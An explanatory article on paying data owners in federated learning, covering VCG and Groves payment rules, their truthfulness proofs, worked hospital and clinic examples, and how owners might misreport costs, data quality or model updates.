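# VCG payments in federated learning: truthful reporting, budget balance, fairness and the Stackelberg alternative

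## Who pays whom in federated learning, and what each side hides

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing the data over. Each party trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which merges them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. Google has since used it to improve its Gboard keyboard, and hospitals, banks and drug companies use it, or try to, where privacy law or commercial caution stops them from pooling records.

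Taking part in federated learning requires money and effort, and those who provide them are often not those who profit from the model, so the group needs a rule for who pays whom. The standard one in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for self-interested participants, is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. It gives each participant a gain equal to the difference its presence makes to the whole group, and under its assumptions nobody gains by lying. However, the payments can exceed what the model earns. The main alternatives are Shapley value payments, which average a participant's contribution over every order in which the group could have formed, and Stackelberg pricing, in which the coordinator announces its terms and the participants respond.

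### One round of training, and what it costs

Training runs in rounds. The server (the coordinating organisation as well as its computer) sends the current model to some or all of the data owners. Each owner trains the model on its own records, usually passing over them several times, and uploads the result. The server then averages the uploads, weighting each owner by its share of the training examples, and uses the average as the model for the next round. If three hospitals hold 600, 300 and 100 scans, every number in the new model is 0.6 times the first hospital's value plus 0.3 times the second's plus 0.1 times the third's. McMahan and colleagues found that this took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method in which each owner takes a single training step before the server averages. Basing payments on these weights is difficult because the server never sees the scans and has to rely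 on the number each hospital reports.

Owners give up different things to take part. For phones, the scarce resource is communication. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones upload at 1 MB/s or less and join only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, and they treated the burden of computing as negligible by comparison. For a firm developing self-driving cars, the main expense is gathering data, because someone has to drive to collect each new data point. Owners also lose some privacy. An update carries less information than the raw records, but in one simple kind of text model it reveals exactly which words the user typed.

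Organisations report a different mix of costs. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federations between organisations. Few of them worried about computing, partly because the datasets were small, with dozens to low hundreds of records per institution in one domain. They talked about the engineering work of building a common data pipeline, getting approval from each legal team, and letting competitors benefit from data that had been an advantage. No invoice records that last cost, which matters once a payment rule asks owners to state their costs.

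### Servers that buy and owners who share

Money can flow in two directions. In one, which may be called the buying case, a server with outside revenue pays data owners for their contributions, and the owners have no use for the model themselves. Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, describe phone federations this way, with anywhere from a hundred to ten billion devices training a model for a third party, such as the company behind an app. The usual market form is a reverse auction. The server announces that it wants model updates, owners bid the price at which they would supply them, and low bids win (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025, *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*).

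In the sharing case, the data owners are also the model's users. A few dozen hospitals or banks train a model because each wants it, and money passes among them or from them to the server. The problem is free-riding. One hospital's use of the model takes nothing from another's, so each would like the others to supply the data. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, analyzed this problem when the server gives everyone the full model and owners draw the same kind of data at different costs per example. An owner working alone collects data until one more example would improve accuracy by less than it costs. In a federation, the owner with the lowest cost still does this, and the others collect nothing because more examples aren't worth their higher costs. The federation therefore gets only as much data as the lowest-cost owner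 would have collected alone. If the task is too expensive for any single owner to start, nobody starts, which removes much of the reason to federate.

*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) uses a payoff that rises with the pooled data and flattens out. In the simplest version of its formula, S units of data give every owner a payoff of 1 − 1/(S + 1). Suppose four identical clinics share a model and a unit of data costs its collector 0.01. One more unit is worth 1/(S + 1)² to the clinic that collects it, so collection stops when that value falls to 0.01, at S = 9. The unit is worth the same to each of the other three clinics, so the four clinics' joint gain, payoffs minus costs, is largest when 4/(S + 1)² = 0.01, at S = 19. Clinics acting on their own therefore collect less than half the data that would serve them best, but their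 joint gain is only slightly lower, 3.51 instead of 3.61, because the payoff is already flattening.

The waste can be far larger when owners hold different data. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) gives an example with two owners, Alice and Bob, and two types of case. Suppose 98% of Alice's cases are of one type and 2% of the other, and Bob's proportions are the reverse. Both need a model trained on both types. One example from each owner covers both types with probability 96%. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 150 examples for a 95% chance of including her rare type. Neither can do better by changing only their own contribution, so this arrangement can persist.

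Payments can fix this without outside money. Alkarmi and colleagues adapt a rule from the theory of public goods that refunds each owner's data cost, then charges a tax reflecting what the owner gains from the pooled data. The tax is 0.0475 for each of the four clinics. If one clinic collects 10 units and the others collect 3 each, that clinic receives 0.1 − 0.0475 = 0.0525, the other three each pay 0.0175, and the payments sum to zero. Every clinic ends up with 0.9025, compared with the 0.81 it could reach by training alone.

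Owners' incentives depend a good deal on whether the model can be withheld. Procaccia and colleagues treat the model as a good that everyone enjoys once it exists. Alkarmi and colleagues let the server threaten to withhold it from owners who don't take part. Instead of using money, Karimireddy and colleagues have the server return a less accurate model to owners who contribute less.

Existing federations between organisations do none of this. Everyone Kuo and colleagues interviewed worked under legal contracts, and neither the organisations nor the platforms serving them were actively considering incentive algorithms. Partners tended to be of similar size, because members with the least or worst data gain the most from a shared model and the others resent it. Unequal federations, where payments would matter most, may never form and so never turn up in interviews. That seems at least as likely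 as the other possible explanation, that organisations don't need payments.

### What is private

Both cases fit one formula. An owner's utility is its benefit from the model, plus the payment it receives, minus its cost:

u = b + p − c

In the buying case, b is zero and p is normally positive. In the sharing case, owners take part to get b, and p is negative for an owner who pays in. Payments only move money between members of the group, so they cancel out of its total, leaving the social surplus, which is the value the model creates minus the owners' total costs.

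The server needs b and c to maximise that surplus, but it can observe neither. *A VCG-based Fair Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Cong, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives each owner two pieces of private information: the quality of its data, a measure that also rises with quantity, and a "cost type" that determines how expensive the data is to supply. Owners report both, and nothing guarantees that the reports are true. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists self-reporting, typically of data size and computing capacity, as the most straightforward way to measure contributions. An owner that expects to be paid has reason to overstate its costs and its data.

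The sharing case adds a third piece of private information, the model's value to each user. A hospital that expects to be charged in proportion to its benefit has an incentive to understate that benefit. The owners may also be competitors, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives as a reason why incentives for honest participation matter especially between organisations.

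Servers also hide information. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya note that participants often cannot see how much the finished model earns. Cong and colleagues assume that revenue is a known function of the data supplied, but a data owner whose payment depends on that function has to trust the server that pays them.

Some federations mix the two cases, with owners who supply data for money and also use the resulting model. In a 2024 revision of their paper, Cong and colleagues separate the roles by assuming that the coordinator can charge each user the model's full value to that user. An owner then gains nothing as a user by misreporting as a supplier. This assumption is strong because it requires users' valuations to be correlated in a way the coordinator already understands.

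### Four goals

A payment rule usually has to meet four goals. According to the same revision, the field has written these goals into IEEE P3652.1, the standard for federated machine learning. The IEEE approved the standard in September 2020, and it remains active (IEEE, 2021). It is a guide to building federations that covers privacy, security and regulation as well as economics, and it does not impose a payment rule.

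*Truthfulness*, which economists call dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, means that honest reporting is each owner's best choice whatever the others report. An owner therefore need not guess what its rivals will claim. The rule that Alkarmi and colleagues adapt meets a weaker standard, in which the best outcome arises in a Nash equilibrium, where each owner's choice is best given what the others are actually doing.

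*Maximum social surplus* means that the rule selects the contributions that maximize value minus cost. For the four clinics, that is 19 units of data, not 9.

*Individual rationality* means that no owner is worse off joining than staying out. In the buying case, an owner that stays out gets zero, so its payment must at least cover its cost. In the sharing case, an owner that stays out can still train on its own data, so joining must leave it at least as well off as training alone. A clinic alone would collect 9 units and keep 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81.

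*Budget balance* can be weak or exact. Under weak balance the coordinator never adds outside money, so payments to the owners total no more than the revenue in the buying case and no more than zero in the sharing case. Exact balance also requires that no money is left over. A buying server can keep a leftover as profit, so weak balance is often enough for it. Clinics sharing a model have no obvious place to put leftover money, and returning it to them can change what they stand to gain from each report. No rule meets all four goals with exact balance in every case. The surveys by Tu and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues use the term more loosely, for payments that stay within a budget fixed in advance.

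### Three hospitals and a server

Suppose a server wants to train a diagnostic model and sell access to it, and three hospitals could supply data. Taking part costs hospital A 10, B 20 and C 25, and only the hospital itself knows its cost. A model trained with any one hospital earns 60, with any two 100, and with all three 130.

| Hospitals taking part | Revenue | Total cost | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
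| A | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| A and B | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| A and C | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| B and C | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| A, B and C | 130 | 55 | 75 |

All three hospitals should take part. The first adds 60 to revenue, the second 40 and the third 30, which exceeds even C's cost. These datasets are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less when the others are present.

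The natural rule is to ask each hospital its cost, pick the group with the largest surplus at the stated costs, and pay each member what it stated. If everyone is honest, the server pays 55 and keeps 75, and each hospital breaks even. If A instead claims 29, the surplus at the stated costs is 130 − 29 − 20 − 25 = 56 with all three hospitals and 55 with only B and C. The server therefore keeps A and pays it 29 for work that cost 10, a gain of 19. B and C can overstate their costs in the same way, since the server accepts any claim below 30 when the other two are honest. If all three claim 29, the server still takes them all, because it keeps 130 − 87 = 43, compared with 42 from any pair, and it pays 87 for work that cost 55.

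So far the lying has only moved money from the server to the hospitals, and the surplus is still 75. Lying can lower the surplus when a hospital does not know where the ceiling is. Suppose C thinks the revenue a third hospital adds is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 40, while A and B report honestly. If C claims x in that range, it gains x − 25 with probability (40 − x)/20. C's expected gain is largest at x = 32.5, about 2.8, while honesty would earn it nothing. But the true figure is 30, so the server turns C away and trains with A and B. The surplus drops to 70 because C's data would have added 30 in revenue and C would have supplied it for 25.

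Paying owners exactly their costs can sometimes work. Procaccia and colleagues pay each owner what its samples cost and prove that honesty is then its best choice. In their model, owners report what their data looks like, and the cost per sample is not private information. Because the payment cancels the cost, an owner's utility depends only on whether the model meets its accuracy target, and a false description of its data cannot improve that.

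When costs are private and hospital C's claimed cost determines both whether it takes part and how much it receives, C has a reason to overstate that cost. Under VCG payments, the claim still determines whether C takes part, but the amount it receives depends on the revenue figures and on what A and B report.

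## The VCG payment rule and why honesty is the best reply

The idea of separating the price from the claim comes from Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. Vickrey imagined a public agency that buys the whole supply of a commodity and resells it. The agency needs every seller's true costs to set the right quantity, but every seller has an incentive to distort them. Vickrey proposed paying a seller, for each unit, the price the market would have reached if that seller had stopped at that unit. A seller's own report then determines how much it sells, while the other traders' reports determine the price it gets for each unit. A seller that understates its costs receives orders for extra units that bring in less than they cost to make, and one that overstates its costs loses profitable orders.

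The best-known version is the sealed-bid auction of a single item, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who offers less than its true value risks losing a profitable purchase and saves nothing, because its own bid doesn't set the price. If it offers more than its true value, the only extra auctions it wins are those where the price is above that value. The same logic applies when the server is the buyer. If it needed data from only one of the three hospitals, whose costs are 10, 20 and 25, A would win and receive 20, the second-lowest cost. Vickrey also noted that bidders no longer have to spend time guessing what their rivals will do. He found that charging the third-highest bid would be worse, because a bidder could then gain by bidding above its value. It would sometimes beat a rival's bid that was higher than its value and pay a third-highest bid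 that was lower.

*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) applied similar reasoning to goods that a whole group uses at once, as clinics use a shared model. Each user starts with an assigned share of the cost, then states what the good is worth to them. Every user pays their share, and a user whose statement changes the outcome also pays for the loss this causes the others.

Suppose three clinics are considering a model that costs 30, split into equal shares of 10, and they value it at 18, 9 and 7. The values add up to 34, so the clinics build it. The two that value it least lose 1 and 3 on their shares and would not have built it by themselves, so the clinic that values it at 18 pays an extra 4, equal to their combined loss. It pays 14 in total and comes out 4 ahead. The clinic that values the model at 7 would rather stop the project, and could do so by claiming a value of 2.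 But it would then have to pay 7, the joint gain the other two would miss, and get no model. If it reports honestly, it loses only 3. That loss is tolerable when a government can impose the shares, but not when clinics are free to leave.

In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered a conglomerate whose head divides a scarce resource among divisions based on their managers' reports. A manager may get more of the resource by lying. Groves compared three ways of paying managers. A fixed wage for making the right decision works only if the head already knows what that decision is. A share of total profit removes the reason to lie, but makes each manager's pay depend on the other managers' decisions. Groves proposed the third way, in which a manager keeps their own division's profit and the head pays them the profit that the other divisions should make, given the reports, minus a constant.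 The manager's income is then the whole firm's expected profit minus the constant, so the manager, like the head, wants to maximize the firm's expected profit.

The constant was the main addition. Any constant works, so Groves had found a family of payment rules, which includes the pivot rule that Clarke's idea suggests. Groves showed only that honesty is best when the other managers are honest too. The stronger result is that honesty is best whatever the others report. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits it to a 1975 paper by Groves and Loeb, and credits Clarke with the case where a single number describes each participant.

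### The rule for buying data

Cong and colleagues adapted the rule to a server that buys data. The server still trains with the group whose surplus at the reported costs is highest, and that surplus is S*. Then, for each owner i, it repeats the calculation as if i did not exist, which gives S*(without i), and pays

payment to i = S* − S*(without i) + i's reported cost

The payment refunds the owner's reported cost and adds its marginal contribution, the amount by which its presence raises the best achievable surplus. An owner the server leaves out has no cost to refund and a marginal contribution of zero, so it receives nothing. The server can always leave an owner out, so S* is at least S*(without i), and an honest owner never loses by joining.

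The payment formula adds back the owner's claimed cost, but S* already subtracts that cost, so the two cancel. The payment therefore equals the revenue of the chosen group, minus the costs that the other members report, minus S*(without i). The owner's claim affects the payment only through the server's choice of group.

In the general Groves form, any number h(i) can replace S*(without i), as long as the server calculates it without using i's report:

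payment to i = S* + i's reported cost − h(i)

Honesty is best for every choice of h(i), but that choice greatly affects how much the server pays. With h(i) = 0, the server would pay hospital A 75 + 10 = 85, B 95 and C 100, a total of 280 for a model that earns 130. The pivot rule sets h(i) equal to S*(without i). It is named after the pivotal participant, one whose presence changes what the group does.

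### The proof

Let i be any owner, and let the other owners submit any reports, true or false. For each group G that the server might choose, let T(G) be the group's surplus calculated with i's *true* cost and the other owners' *reported* costs.

1. Owner i's gain is its payment minus its true cost. Since the payment is the group's revenue, minus the other members' reported costs, minus h(i), the gain equals T(G) − h(i).
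2. Nothing that i reports can change h(i). The owner can raise its gain only by getting the server to choose a group with a higher T.
3. The server chooses the group with the highest surplus at the reported costs. If i reports its true cost, that surplus is T, so the server chooses the group that is best for i.
4. If i lies, the server maximises something other than T. It may pick the same group anyway, in which case i gains exactly as much as before. Or it may pick another one, whose T can't be higher. No lie does better than the truth.

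Honesty is a dominant strategy because the argument never assumes that the other owners are honest; T uses whatever they report. The dominance is only weak, since many lies don't reduce the liar's payoff, and the rule gives an owner no reason to avoid those.

The proof also covers owners that report how much data they hold. In the model of Cong and colleagues, the server may accept any part of an owner's data. If an owner reports only half of its data, the server could have chosen any of the remaining options after a full report too. Hiding data therefore can't raise the best achievable surplus, so it can't raise the owner's gain, which rises and falls with that surplus.

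### Payments to the three hospitals

With all three hospitals the surplus is 75, and at honest reports the pivot rule gives these payments:

| Hospital | True cost | Best surplus without it | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 55 | 75 − 55 + 10 = 30 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 65 | 75 − 65 + 20 = 30 | 10 |
| C | 25 | 70 | 75 − 70 + 25 = 30 | 5 |

The server pays the hospitals 90 of its 130 in revenue and keeps 40. Each hospital receives 30 because losing any one of them lowers revenue from 130 to 100 and leaves the other two in place. A hospital with lower costs keeps more of that 30. In other cases the payments can differ. When the server needs only one hospital, B replaces A if A is absent, so A receives B's cost of 20.

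Suppose C claims 28 instead of its true cost of 25. The reported surplus with all three hospitals falls to 72, still above the 70 that A and B produce alone, so C stays in. Its payment is 72 − 70 + 28 = 30, the same as if it had reported truthfully. If C claims 32, the reported surplus with all three is 68, so the server trains with only A and B, and C loses its profit of 5. Claiming less than 25 doesn't help either, since the payment remains 30. If C's true cost were 33, a claim of 28 would get it in, but at a loss of 3.

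When the server paid hospitals whatever they claimed, C had to guess how much it could claim, and its best guess gave it an expected gain of about 2.8. Under VCG payments, C can claim 25 without guessing the ceiling. It joins whenever the third hospital adds more than 25, and it receives the full amount added. If it holds the same beliefs about that amount, it expects to gain about 5.6. The surplus is also no longer lost because C accidentally claimed too much.

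A hospital's lie can still affect the others' payments. If A claimed 45, the server would drop it and pay B and C 40 each instead of 30. Honesty would remain the best choice for B and C.

### How far the payments could differ

A server that wants a cheaper payment rule has few options if it must always choose the best group and keep honesty the best reply to whatever the others report. Suppose A and B report their true costs, so the server should choose C whenever C's cost is below 30. All claims below 30 lead to the same group, so the server must pay C a single amount for all of them, or C would submit whichever claim paid most. For the same reason, it must pay C a single amount for all claims above 30.

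The payment C receives for taking part must exceed the payment it receives for staying out by exactly 30. If the gap were 27 and C's cost were 28, C would do better to claim a cost above 30 and stay out, and the server would lose a hospital worth including. If the gap were 33 and C's cost were 32, C would do better to claim a cost below 30 and be included, even though its true cost is too high. C must therefore receive 30 + x when it takes part and x when it doesn't, which is the Groves form. Here x may depend on the reports of A and B but not on C's own.

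If owners are free to stay away, x cannot be negative, because C would then pay for being turned down. The pivot rule sets x to zero, so no cheaper rule achieves truthfulness, maximum surplus and individual rationality together. This assumes that C's cost might be above 30. A server that knew the cost was at most 27 could offer 27 and be sure that C would accept.

In *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, Laffont and Green (1977) proved the general version, that the rules that make honesty dominant and the outcome efficient are exactly the ones Groves proposed. Their proof assumes that the possible valuations include at least every continuous function. This is a strong assumption for data owners, whose costs usually follow some simple pattern.

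Holmström showed that a much narrower range is enough, provided the possible valuations are "smoothly connected". This means that a smooth path of possible valuations links any two of them, and that values change at a bounded rate along the path. Every convex set, meaning one that contains all mixtures of its members, meets this condition. For example, a hospital's possible costs meet it if they include every number between 0 and 50.

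The condition matters because the payment rule is no longer unique when there are gaps in the possible costs. Suppose everyone knows that C's cost is either 25 or 35, and the server wants C only at 25. The server can then pay any amount from 25 to 35 without giving C a reason to lie. At a payment of 26, C gains 1 by reporting honestly if its cost is 25, and would lose 9 by reporting 25 if its cost is 35. A server that knows costs come in a few standard tiers can therefore save money. Holmström nonetheless called the uniqueness result negative, since Groves payments need not sum to zero and narrowing the possible valuations seldom produces new truthful rules.

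A mechanism can also depart from the Groves form and stay truthful if it restricts what owners are able to report. In their 2020 version, Cong and colleagues add a payment that rises with the owner's own reported data quality, which the Groves form forbids. Owners still report honestly because the extra payment discourages understatement and the model assumes that an owner cannot report better data than it has. Holmström's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes each participant can submit any report from the permitted set. Whether owners are in fact unable to overstate their data quality depends on what the server can check.

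Kevin Roberts asked in 1979 what happens if the server gives up on the largest surplus and chooses groups in some other way. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state the answer precisely. Suppose there are at least three possible outcomes, every participant may attach any value whatever to each of them, and each outcome occurs for some set of reports. Then honesty can be dominant only if the choice maximises

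λ₁v₁(a) + λ₂v₂(a) + … + λₙvₙ(a) − κ(a)

where vᵢ(a) is participant i's value for outcome a, the weights λ are not negative and not all zero, and κ(a) is a fixed number for each outcome. Economists call such a rule an affine maximiser. The server may favour some participants or some outcomes, but only in this rigid way.

For example, if the server offers every hospital a fixed price of 22, A and B accept and C declines. The server keeps 100 − 44 = 56 instead of 40, while the surplus falls from 75 to 70. In effect, the server gives all the hospitals equal weight and treats each one's data as worth 22.

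Roberts' theorem restricts federated learning less than it may seem. It assumes that values are unrestricted, but a hospital's cost is zero for every group that excludes it and, in the simplest model, the same for every group that includes it. The server could offer A a price of 22, and offer C 22 if A claims a cost below 15 and 27 otherwise. Both hospitals would report honestly because neither can influence its own price, yet this rule is not an affine maximiser. Mishra and Sen give another truthful rule outside Roberts' family when all values lie between 0 and 1, and Marchant and Mishra point out that the theorem fails with only two outcomes. A designer who will accept less than the maximum surplus therefore has more freedom than Roberts' theorem suggests, but the results of Laffont and Green and of Holmström leave almost no freedom to a designer who insists on the maximum.

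### What the proof assumes

The calculation of an owner's gain assumes that utility is linear in money, meaning that one more unit of payment is worth the same to an owner however much it has already received. Clarke similarly had to assume that a person's demand for the public good does not change with income. A clinic that becomes less willing to pay for a model after a large tax bill violates this assumption. Risk aversion doesn't change this result, because honesty is best whatever the others report. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts' theorem to one family of utilities that are not linear in money, with the added conditions that nobody loses by taking part and nobody receives a subsidy. A server that pays for data does not meet the second condition as it stands.

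Values must also be private, meaning that each owner's cost depends only on what that owner knows. A bank that worries about strengthening a competitor may not know its own cost, because that cost depends on how much the competitor would gain, and only the competitor knows that. In that case, the bank has no single cost it could honestly report.

Step 3 of the proof requires the server to find the true optimum. Three hospitals form only eight possible groups, counting the empty one, but thirty owners form more than a billion, and the server has to solve the problem again without each owner it pays. If it picks a good group instead of the best one, an owner might be able to get a group that suits it better by lying. The server must also apply the formula as announced. Vickrey foresaw that a seller might plant a fake second bid to raise the price, and suggested that a trusted third party collect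 the bids and release them together. A server buying data could similarly be tempted to invent a cheap rival to lower a hospital's payment.

The proof compares only reports and assumes that the chosen hospitals deliver the contributions they promised. The server pays C 30 because C's promised contribution would add 30 to revenue. If C sent worthless updates at no cost instead, it would keep the whole 30 as profit.

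Finally, each participant must act alone and under one identity. Vickrey and Clarke both set collusion aside in their proofs. If A and B paid C to claim 45, the server would reject C and pay A and B 40 each. Their combined profit would rise by 20, more than enough to compensate C for its lost profit of 5. Vickrey also noticed that participants can gain by merging. If A and B reported as a single owner, removing them would leave the server with only C and a surplus of 35. The server would then pay the pair 75 − 35 + 30 = 70, instead of the 60 they receive separately.

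## What owners can misreport: costs, data quality, model updates and identities

The server never has to check hospital C's reported costs, because under VCG they can change only which group the server chooses. Other reports can also change how much revenue the server expects or how many owners it counts. The proof covers some of these reports only under extra assumptions and does not cover others.

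### Data quality

Suppose hospital C has no useful scans. It generates fake ones at no cost and reports them as ordinary data. The server expects a model trained with all three hospitals to earn 130, so it pays each hospital 30, but the model earns only 100. If C had admitted this, the server would have trained with A and B alone and paid them 40 each. C gains 30 by lying, of which 20 comes out of the honest hospitals' payments and 10 out of the server's profit, which falls from 20 to 10.

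The proof fails at its first step, which treats the revenue the server expects as certain, even though C has raised that expectation without raising the actual revenue.

Cong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming, in a single remark in their proof, that owners cannot report better data than they own. The proof compares a false report with an honest one from which the server accepts the same data. This works for an owner that hides data. But if an owner with 100 scans reports 200 and the server accepts them all, the server cannot accept the same amount from the honest report, which has only 100.

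An owner can easily break the assumption by duplicating data. If it copies each of its 100 scans, it has 200 files, and a server that counts files will estimate revenue as if all 200 scans were distinct. The copies also distort the model by increasing the owner's weight in the average. If three hospitals hold 600, 300 and 100 scans, the smallest would raise its weight from 0.1 to 0.18 by copying each scan once.

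If the server can't check the data, no payment rule can both reward data quality and keep reports truthful. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Multi-Party Machine Learning*, show that if owners can pass off weak data as strong, any truthful mechanism must leave all owners equally well off. If strong data earned more, an owner with weak data would report strong data and receive the same treatment. Their model leaves out the cost of supplying data. Where good data costs more to gather, equal payments would leave its owners worse off than those who fake it.

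Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the platform checks every dataset and counts only its "valid" size. An owner can still understate its data by withholding records or mixing in fake ones, but it can't overstate it. With that restriction, the VCG proof covers quality too. Cong and colleagues suggest measuring quality by how much a dataset improves the model, which a server can do if it has test data it trusts.

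Imperfect checks can also work if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an audit catches C's fake scans one time in five, and C then forfeits its payment and pays a fine. Cheating still brings in 30 the other four times, or 24 on average, so the fine must exceed 120 to deter it. That is nearly all the revenue the model was supposed to earn, and a small hospital might not be able to pay it.

### Checking one owner's data against the others'

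A server without test data can use the other owners' data as its yardstick. The Cramér-von Mises test is a standard way of judging whether two samples come from the same distribution. For any value, it compares the share of each sample that lies at or below that value, and it adds up the squared gaps over all the data points. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, adapted this test into a reward for honest data. Suppose the owners hold blood pressure readings. For each owner, the server does the following:

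1. It pools the other owners' readings and picks one at random, say 130.
2. It finds the share of the remaining pooled readings that are at or below 130, say 60%.
3. It predicts that share from the owner's own submission, using a prior, which is a shared belief about which distributions are likely. Say the prediction is 55%.
4. It records the squared gap, 0.05² = 0.0025, as the owner's loss. The higher the loss, the lower the reward.

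The prediction in the third step is the expected share given the submission, and no other prediction from the same information has a lower expected squared error. An owner that submits its real readings gets the best prediction its knowledge allows. Submitting anything else gives the server a distorted version of that knowledge. Duplicating readings doesn't help, because the server treats the copies as new evidence and gives the readings too much weight.

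More real data also lowers the expected loss, unless one more reading would give the server no new information. For continuous data, an honest owner with n readings has an expected loss of at most (1/n + 1/m)/6, where m is the number of readings the server compares them with. When m is 1,000, that limit is about 0.0018 for an owner with 100 readings and 0.0003 for one with 1,000.

Because the loss always lies between 0 and 1, it converts easily into a payment. Clinton and colleagues construct payments that are never negative and stay within a fixed budget, without assuming a particular data distribution. The simplest payment of this kind would give each of ten owners 100 × (1 − loss) from a budget of 1,000. An owner with 100 readings would then expect at least 99.8 and one with 1,000 readings almost exactly 100, so few owners would bother to collect more. To reward extra data, the server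 has to magnify these differences, but if it magnifies them far enough, an unlucky honest owner could owe money.

It is hard to state a prior for text or images, so a second version does without one. The server uses an existing neural network to convert each item into several hundred numbers. It then adds some of the other owners' data to the submission, compares the combined sample with the rest of their data, and averages the loss over those numbers. Honesty is only approximately the best strategy in this version. With 5,000 items on each side of the comparison, a lie cannot lower the expected loss by more than 0.0001. But an honest owner's expected loss is also at most 0.0001, so the theorem does not rule out a lie that removes most of it.

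The experiments give better evidence. In one, every owner held 500 questions from a reading-comprehension dataset, and one owner doubled its submission with sentences written by Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. That owner's average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. When each owner held 2,500 questions, it rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. Doubling a set of 1,000 flower photographs with generated ones raised the loss from 0.0002 to 0.0032. Ordinary two-sample tests also caught these fakes. But in a simpler simulation with yes-or-no data, an owner could lower its loss under those tests by padding its submission with simulated answers, while the new loss penalised the padding. Both generators were small, and a better one would produce fakes that are harder to tell from real data.

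This guarantee is weaker than the one VCG gives for costs, because honesty is best only if the other owners are honest. It also assumes that everyone's data comes from the same distribution. A children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals would have unusual readings and a high loss without having lied. The server also compares the submitted data directly, although federated learning is meant to keep that data away from the server. Clinton and colleagues include a version they call federated learning, in which the server gives each owner more or less of the others' data depending on its loss, but the owners still submit data.

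The method also does not deal with private costs. Clinton and colleagues let owners decide how much data to collect, but assume that everyone knows the cost of each item. Cong and colleagues assume that costs are private and that owners do not overstate quality. Neither result covers an owner that can lie about both cost and quality.

### Model updates

In the sharing case, owners have a different reason to lie. Each wants the shared model to suit its own data, so it may exaggerate its updates. Zhang, Wei and Berry (2021), in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, analysed an owner that multiplies every update by the same number. This has the same effect as multiplying the owner's weight in the federation, and as the multiplier grows, the shared model approaches the one the owner would have trained alone. Owners with a lot of unusual data have the most to gain. In a simulation with two owners,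 one with 50 samples and the other with 400, the smaller owner did best with a multiplier slightly above 1 when their data were similar, and with an infinitely large one when their data differed greatly.

The remedy is a weighted VCG payment, which in this case flows from the owners to the server. Let p be an owner's weight in the federation, and let its loss be the model's average error on its data:

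payment by the owner = (1/p) × (the others' weighted loss with the shared model − the lowest weighted loss they could reach without the owner)

The owner's loss plus this payment equals the federation's weighted loss divided by p, minus an amount the owner can't influence. The owner's total therefore falls whenever the federation's weighted loss falls. Since honest updates lead to the model with the lowest weighted loss for the federation, the owner has no reason to exaggerate.

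Suppose three owners with equal weights are estimating a single number. The first two owners' data point to 0 and the third's to 6, and each owner's loss is the squared distance between the shared estimate and its own. If all three report honestly, the shared estimate is the average, 2. Including owner 3 moves the estimate from 0 to 2, which raises the other two owners' losses by 4 each, so owner 3 pays 8. Without owner 1, the other two would settle on 3 and lose 9 each, or 18 together. With owner 1, they lose 4 and 16, or 20 together, so owner 1 pays the difference of 2, as does owner 2.

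Without payments, owner 3 can report 18. The average is then 6, exactly what it wants, and the other two are left with losses of 36 each. The payments make that expensive:

| Owner 3's report | Shared estimate | Its loss | Its payment | Loss plus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 2 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 18 | 6 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Even the mild exaggeration to 9 raises owner 3's total from 24 to 27. When everyone reports honestly, the payments add up to 12, which the server keeps, but rules that guarantee only a weaker form of truthfulness can return such money.

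The payment treats one unit of loss as equal to one unit of money for every owner. If owner 3 instead values each unit of loss at two units of money, its total cost is 2 × 16 + 8 = 40 when it reports honestly and 2 × 9 + 18 = 36 when it reports 9. The exaggerated report then accurately reflects how much owner 3 cares about errors, and the resulting estimate of 3 maximises the surplus. But the server cannot tell from the updates whether owner 3 cares more about accuracy or just has unusual data.

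The example shows only that honesty is best for owners that have joined. None of these three would join, because joining costs owner 3 a total of 24 and the others 6 each, while each would lose nothing by keeping its own estimate. In practice, owners join because a model trained only on their own few samples does badly on new cases.

Zhang and colleagues use risk bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a trained model does on new cases than the best possible model. For an owner training alone, the bound is inversely proportional to its number of samples. In a federation, the part of the bound due to scarce data can be much smaller, but a second part grows with the distance between the owner's data and the average owner's. They assume that a single federation of all owners has a bound at least as tight as any arrangement that splits them into separate groups.

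One such split separates a single owner from all the rest. If joint training has a lower total loss than this split, joining reduces the owner's loss by more than it raises the others' total loss. The owner's payment equals that increase, so its loss plus its payment is no higher than its loss from training alone. This is how Zhang and colleagues obtain voluntary participation.

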